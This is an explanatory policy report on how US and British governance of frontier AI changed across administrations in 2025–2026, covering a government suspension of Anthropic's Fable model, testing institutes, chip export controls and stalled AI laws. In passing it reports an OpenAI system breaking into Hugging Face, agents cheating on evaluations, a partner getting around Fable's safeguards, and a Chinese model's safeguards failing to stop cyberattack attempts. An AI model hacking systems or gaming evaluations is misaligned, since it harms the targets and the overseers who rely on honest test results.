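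Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said that it supported a government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety.

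The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence, without public rulemaking. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these provisions fit the letter poorly. The letter covered foreigners from every country, and the law treats giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export only if the technology is "released". A user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of such answers, but Commerce had earlier stated that merely potential access to a technology is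 not a release.

The Trump administration had also narrowed the government's options in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. The listing would not have settled the Fable dispute, though, because ordinary users never receive the weights.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, ending an 18-day ban. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on July 1 (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

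The suspension did not breach the June order, whose clause against licensing applies only to the voluntary scheme. Another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, so the promise of a voluntary system gave developers less protection than it seemed to. The letter also came at a bad time, seven weeks before the agencies' August 1 deadline for designing the scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach.

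### The August framework and the September pact

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that it covers assessments of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Participating companies can presumably read the terms, but voters and most researchers cannot check whether the government keeps to them.

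Trump's next step came after an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), and to give staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking. They also accepted independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which identified no means of enforcement. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also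 planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The pact is broader than the June order because it covers alignment as well as cyberattacks, and it commits company boards to more than the July 2023 promises did. But as government stewardship, it was a return to July 2023, when the president had announced voluntary promises but had not yet ordered any reporting.

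### Two readings of the record

The case can support the view that executive action is too fragile to rely on. Trump ended a legal duty in a day, a few phone calls delayed even a voluntary replacement, and the Commerce Department shut off a product with hundreds of millions of users and restored it within three weeks. Another draft order, to create a body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress.

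A more hopeful reading is that governments return to testing because of the risk, whatever they promised in a campaign. The people who stopped the May signing delayed it by less than two weeks, and one of them, Zuckerberg, joined the September pact and called it "a start". Trump acted soon after Mythos appeared and again after the Hugging Face attack. His administration had recommended testing in its 2025 action plan, before either event, which suggests that its interest was more than a reaction to headlines.

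The hopeful reading explains the timing and subject of Trump's action better than the form it took. If danger alone had determined policy, a model that alarmed the White House enough to justify an emergency ban should also have led to a compulsory test, but it did not. Hacking returned to the agenda because people had seen AI systems do it. The June order's tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which Biden's definition also included. A government that waits for a demonstration may respond well to dangers that first appear in small incidents, but it would respond too late to one that first appears as a catastrophe.

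The revocation probably mattered less in practice than in law. The reporting requirement under Biden's order had only reached a pilot survey and a proposed rule, and major developers continued to share models voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, says it worked with the American and British governments to test Fable's safeguards before launch. A requirement matters most for developers that would rather not share. The US government went more than sixteen months with neither Biden's requirement nor a presidential order to replace it, and it still has no general rule that makes such developers report what they are training.

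Secrecy makes the new arrangements easier to abandon as well as harder to judge. Biden's order was public, so people could see when it was revoked. A later administration could leave the June 2026 order in force but raise the NSA's classified threshold until no model met it, or stop using the August framework, and few people outside the government and the companies would know.

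## What became of the government institutes that test advanced AI?

Revoking an order cancels the duties in it but does not necessarily close the offices doing related work. Britain and the United States both launched institutes to test frontier models in November 2023. Another party has since taken power in each country, and both institutes still exist under new names. Their survival is weak evidence that their work has continued unchanged. A government can rename such a body without changing its mission, meaning the work that ministers or officials assign to it. The body can also keep its mission but lose capacity, meaning the money, staff, leadership, access to models and freedom to publish that the work requires.

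### A separate legal footing

The US Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in the same week that Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not abolish the institute, because the department had established it separately and on a different legal foundation, as the Conference Board, a business research group, noted at the time. But no statute named the institute, so the commerce secretary could rename it or redirect its work without asking Congress.

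In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results late that year. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to delay a release.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic", and a comparison of the mission statements supports that. The first column below draws on the Commerce Department's 2023 announcement and the institute's 2024 strategy, and the last on the centre's current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards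 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | AI Safety Institute (2023–24) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Develop the science, standards and tests for AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Same |
| Risks | Threats to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
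| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Rival countries' models | No separate task | Assess their capabilities, security flaws and "malign foreign influence" | Same |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with allied institutes on safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Same |

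The 2025 change dropped individual rights and content authentication, and added competition with China. International work changed most. Biden's officials had sought common approaches to safety with allies, while Lutnick asked the centre to resist foreign regulations that burdened American companies. This shift comes close to a policy reversal, although the centre continued to work with the British institute.

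The testing of dangerous capabilities survived almost intact, but the list of demonstrable risks omits loss of control. Because the list is introduced by "such as", the centre can still study that risk, and its research blog has covered how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on evaluations. But a director could drop such work without changing the mission statement.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

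Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" since July 2025. On September 19, 2026, he polled his Truth Social followers about alternatives, and three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" as the replacement at the United Nations (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). An executive order on September 29 made it executive branch policy to use the new term as far as the law permits and to stop acknowledging the old one. Federal statutes still refer to artificial intelligence. The new term can also cause confusion, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities in almost every field.

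That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little changed except the name. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about one of the university's partners, still has the opening sentence of the earlier mission, which matches the current one except that "AI" has become "SI". The six tasks that follow are essentially those Lutnick set in June 2025.

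A research partnership also outlasted both renamings. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed an agreement with the original institute in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on October 28, 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the benchmark has 600 questions about work that could be useful or harmful, such as procedures for making a substance. Roughly 30 frontier models tested by Scale answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The partnership is evidence that expertise and working relationships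 can survive a change of government, though it took 20 months to produce a first benchmark.

### What the centre publishes

Between the two renamings, the centre published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, testing models from the developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It also drafted guidance on automated tests of language models, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The centre also gained wider access to American models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that it had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

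The administration then restricted public information about the centre's work. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order giving the NSA a classified testing role, The Wall Street Journal reported new limits on the centre. Reports said officials had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on June 26, asking it to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

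The restriction cannot have covered everything, because two more assessments came out in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that the Chinese model, released 22 days earlier, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the British institute, covered a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released on July 16 and whose weights anyone would be able to download by July 27. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

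Both July reports concerned Chinese models, so officials may have meant the restriction for American ones, or may have relaxed it after objections such as Budd's. Neither explanation accounts for why the centre's latest evaluations reportedly left out findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Trump's 2025 action plan had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate", and in August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick about the reported omission. If the reports are right, a directive from Trump's own administration lost effect within about a year, although nobody had cancelled it.

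NIST was still announcing guidance from the centre in early December, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). One document covers how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. Another is a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, with comments open until February 22, 2027. But in late November the centre's home page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 among its news. Guidance helps other people test models well, but it doesn't include the government's findings about particular models. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the centre found nothing alarming or found something and kept it secret.

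### An acting director and $10 million

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. An official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was running the centre alongside his main job.

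The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The American shortage began before Trump's second term. Congress first allowed the institute up to $10 million in March 2024, and its regular budget has stayed at that level while the number of models worth testing has grown. Bills before Congress would raise the budget.

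ABC News also reports departures but doesn't say how many. Transformer reports that the centre still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden.

The centre's tests have had little effect on major decisions. It appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technology's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome came from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre played only a minor part.

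### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

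Critics fear that political advisers could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters of the move reply that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is reasonable, because the centre's distance from the president did not protect Burns and left its experts with little influence when the government decided what to do about Fable. Advice from people working closer to the president might at least reach those making the decision.

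However, informal reporting creates no duty to listen to the experts and leaves no public record of their advice. Because the centre withholds its assessments, outsiders cannot compare them with the president's decisions, and a president could cite the centre's expertise for a decision that its tests did not support. Moving three senior people would also leave a small centre with fewer experienced managers, even if they stayed in government.

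The American centre has changed its name twice, changed its mission substantially once and lost some of its capacity. It can still test models, but its permanent leadership and public reporting have weakened. Most of that damage came in 2026, more than a year after Trump took office, so the change of president cannot fully explain it. His administration kept the centre, gave it a new mission and signed up more companies to work with it before undermining it.

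### Britain's institute under two parties

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK AI Safety Institute at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had initial funding of £100 million. Ministers promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. That promise could not bind a later government. The institute was also part of a government department and had no statute of its own, so Labour could have closed it without a vote in Parliament after winning the July 2024 election.

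Labour kept the institute but cut other technology projects. Within a month of taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived the following year.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team, shared with the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. Sunak's government had described a wider range of risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle dropped some of these but kept the most extreme, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The British mission therefore narrowed less than the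 American one, which leaves loss of control out of its list of risks.

UK AISI's capacity has held up well. It has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, by Transformer's count. In July 2026 it published its own results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tests models on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the American testers may have reported flaws privately.

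Britain's institute also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. Yet the institute has had more money than the American centre, and it still publishes its findings. Political ties and a temporary leader are therefore not enough to explain the American centre's troubles.

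Britain's institute changed its name and somewhat narrowed its mission without visibly losing capacity. But it has been through only one change of party, and Labour wanted the institute the Conservatives had built. A future government that didn't want it could cut its budget or stop it from publishing almost as easily as officials did in Washington.

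## Have US controls on AI chip exports survived changes of government?

The US testing centre depends on developers' cooperation, but chip exporters have to obey export controls, and selling a restricted chip abroad without a licence can be a crime. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A government that decides who may buy those chips can therefore influence who builds frontier models. The United States has used this power mainly against China, under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again, so the controls are an unusually good test of whether a binding policy on advanced AI can outlast elections.

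### How one department controls the trade

The power to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed as part of a defence bill. The Act lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list that defines AI chips by their performance, and an Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences even for goods other buyers can get freely. The Bureau can also restrict particular uses, such as making advanced chips in China. Its "foreign direct product" rules cover many goods made abroad with American technology, including most advanced chips.

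The main performance measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on how officials review applications. They refuse nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve them under "case-by-case" review. The Bureau can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips.

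An administration can also change export controls quickly, because the 2018 Act exempts them from the usual court review of agency decisions and from notice and comment, the procedure that slows most federal rules. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect 38 days later. This speed is useful when chips change every year or two, but it also lets later officials undo a rule quickly.

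### Huawei and the October rules

In May 2019, during Trump's first term, the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. A year later it restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to the list. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to withhold a licence ASML needed to export extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and which only ASML makes.

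Controls on China had been light until then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, before May 2020 the Bureau waived licences for many sensitive goods if the Chinese buyer was a civilian. In 2020, exporters needed licences for only 2.1 per cent, by value, of the listed goods with both civilian and military uses sent to China.

Biden kept Trump's measures and went further. WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) reports that on October 7, 2022, his administration introduced controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China, and added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering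 Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, it also covered those with a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lower limits were a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 limits. The H20 was poor for training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

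These revisions were frequent, but they did not reverse the policy's aim. Without the 2023 update, the 2022 rule would have become less effective as companies designed chips to avoid it. In December 2024 Biden's officials added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more manufacturing equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that Trump's first administration had also made major changes to chip controls in its final months. Biden left those changes in place.

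### The diffusion rule

One of Biden's last chip rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, fared much worse. Published on January 15, 2025, five days before he left office, it would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Close allies would have had almost free access, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had no access. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced models. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

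On May 13, two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. Industry and several allied governments had protested against the rule, so the reversal reflected more than party preference. But Commerce made the announcement only in a press release, and the rule stayed in the regulations until its replacement came 18 months later. Until then, companies had to judge how much of it to follow, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. In November 2025 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce would have had to submit to Congress.

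Despite the confusion, companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance a year later.

### Chips at a price

Trump's second administration began by tightening controls on China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia in a private letter that its H20 chip needed an export licence, which closed the gap Biden's officials had left. In July, after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had lobbied the president, the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. No earlier administration had charged exporters a share of their revenue for a licence.

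The H200 decision was a much larger concession, because the H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's. The January 2026 rule moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule had set its main limit at 4,800. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers
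- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American customers
- the buyer would screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from each shipment.

Trump set the government's share at 25 per cent, but collecting it as a charge on exports raised legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the arguments over whether the Act's wording and history rule out such payments. The administration instead imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States, so they have to enter the country before they can go to China.

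The administration argued that selling China good chips, but not the best ones, would keep its developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents replied that Huawei could not make comparable chips in large numbers, so the sales would give China computing power it could not otherwise get. The strength of each argument depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can catch up, because a ban gains more time the further behind they are.

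### The position in late 2026

Commerce tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. The rule mainly targets remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in a foreign data centre instead of importing chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

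The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau fears that chips sent there will reach China. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have American parent companies. The new rule removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The administration had rejected worldwide licensing as too burdensome, but it ended up requiring licences for many of the same countries, without the diffusion rule's limits on quantity.

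The H200 policy remained in force, but by early December Nvidia had stopped selling the chip under licence, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Exports of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, still faced a presumption of denial.

### What lasted and what swung

The legal authority has not changed since 2018. Every administration since then has tried to keep the best chips from China, and Huawei has stayed on the Entity List through two changes of president. Most controls on manufacturing equipment have also lasted. Even the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster describes the record since 2022 as a steady expansion "in fits and starts". That description fits equipment and remote access, but the H200 decision was a retreat.

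The disputes have been about which chips China may buy, which other countries need licences and what the government charges. Six decisions since 2019 have loosened an existing control or restored one that officials had dropped. Two of them concern related controls rather than AI chips themselves.

| Date | Swing | Policy it undid |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Biden's |
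| July 2025 | Commerce lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China | Trump's own, about five weeks old |
| July 2025 | Officials promised licences for the H20 | Trump's own, three months old |
| November 2025 | Commerce suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to firms that listed companies own | Trump's own, six weeks old |
| January 2026 | Commerce opened case-by-case review for the H200 | Biden's, which Trump had kept for a year |
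| November 2026 | Commerce restored country licence requirements | Trump's own, 18 months old |

Only the withdrawal of the diffusion rule came soon after a change of president. The H200 decision undid Biden's policy, but only after Trump had enforced it for most of a year. The other four swings reversed the second Trump administration's own choices. The 2021 handover from Trump to Biden produced no swing, although the two presidents disagreed about most things.

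Negotiations with China explain much of this better than changes of party do. The software restrictions ended as part of a trade truce. The US suspended the ownership rule from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025) after a deal in which China paused its own controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. When a government uses a safety policy as a bargaining chip, the policy can change with the negotiations, whichever party is in power.

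The count covers only six cases, all from one unusual presidency, and gives each swing equal weight even though the swings differed in size. The H200 decision affected far more computing power than the software episode, which lasted only weeks.

### Effects on chips, China and allies

According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. It then took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and sold no H20s to customers in China in the next quarter. After the restriction was lifted, H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million. Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The US government could stop sales in a day, but could not restore them without China's agreement. Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors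 to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

These are legal sales only. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. That range is so wide that it is hard to say how many chips any one policy change added to or removed from China's supply.

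Buyers have also stocked up when they expected tighter rules. In August 2023, two months before the A800 lost its exemption, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly from fear of new controls. Similarly, China's share of ASML's sales of chipmaking machines rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in early 2024. Stockpiling cannot explain all of this, because demand for AI was growing everywhere and ASML was working through old orders. But a control will restrict less if buyers expect it and can stock up first.

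China's substitution of its own chips for American ones is harder to measure. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. As the official responsible for the controls, he had a reason to present them as working. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that the ban on ASML's best machines should prevent China from making the most advanced chips, at the two- and three-nanometre level. If so, the controls that changed least have probably slowed Chinese chipmakers the most. Changes in American policy gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, since they could not count on next year's supply of Nvidia chips. However, China was working towards self-sufficiency under its "Made in China 2025" plan before any of these controls existed.

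The United States needs allies to control the supply of chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, after negotiations with the Biden administration, and kept them through the changes in US policy in 2025. According to CSIS (2025), Germany, South Korea and Taiwan also hold essential parts of the supply chain, and the American strategy depends on what allies can enforce. The European Commission would need the consent of all 27 member states to gain the power to impose such controls itself. Allies are probably less willing to ask their own companies to give up sales in China when Washington has just approved Nvidia's, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

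### Congress tries to take the decision back

The dispute over chips is as much between Congress and the White House as between the parties, because many members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls than the president does. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over his dealings with China when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. Two months later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on remote access, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

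Congress usually legislates on export controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill.

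In July 2026 senators tried again with three measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks sponsored, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
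- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The House's version of the defence bill did not contain the chip measures, so their inclusion depended on negotiations between the chambers, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. This time, leaders of both chambers agreed to include them, and on December 3 the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker to give the approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Huang, who had opposed Banks's earlier bill, said he supported the new one. But neither chamber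 had passed the final text by December 4, and negotiators had already softened a ban on servicing Chinese equipment into a licence requirement.

If the measures become law, a president could no longer approve Blackwell sales to China by changing a licensing policy. The protection would still be limited. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has been able to block an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto, so stopping a licence that a president wanted to grant would usually take two-thirds of both houses. The Blackwell ban could also be brief. If Trump signed it in December 2026 and Congress did not extend it, the 18-month minimum would end in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office.

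## Why are laws on frontier AI so often delayed, and do laws that are hard to pass last longer?

Supporters of tighter chip controls can attach their measures to the annual defence bill, but supporters of laws on AI models have no similar bill to use. As of early December 2026, Congress had not imposed a general safety duty on developers of frontier models. Elsewhere, Britain has not introduced the law it promised in 2024, Canada's bill did not pass, and the European Union passed a law and then postponed a large part of it.

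### Britain, Canada and the European Union

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a parliamentary session. Ministers first planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly for fear of driving AI companies away. By June they preferred a broader bill that would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI, but it would have to wait for the next session. More than two years after the manifesto promise, there is still no bill.

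In June 2022 Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected to that gap and to the lack of public consultation, and in late 2023 the minister responsible proposed long amendments, including duties for general-purpose models. The governing Liberals had no majority, and in autumn 2024 a dispute with the opposition over government documents blocked most business in the House of Commons. On January 6, 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had the session of Parliament ended, which killed the bill. The Liberals won the election that April, but their new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said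 he would not bring the old bill back as it stood.

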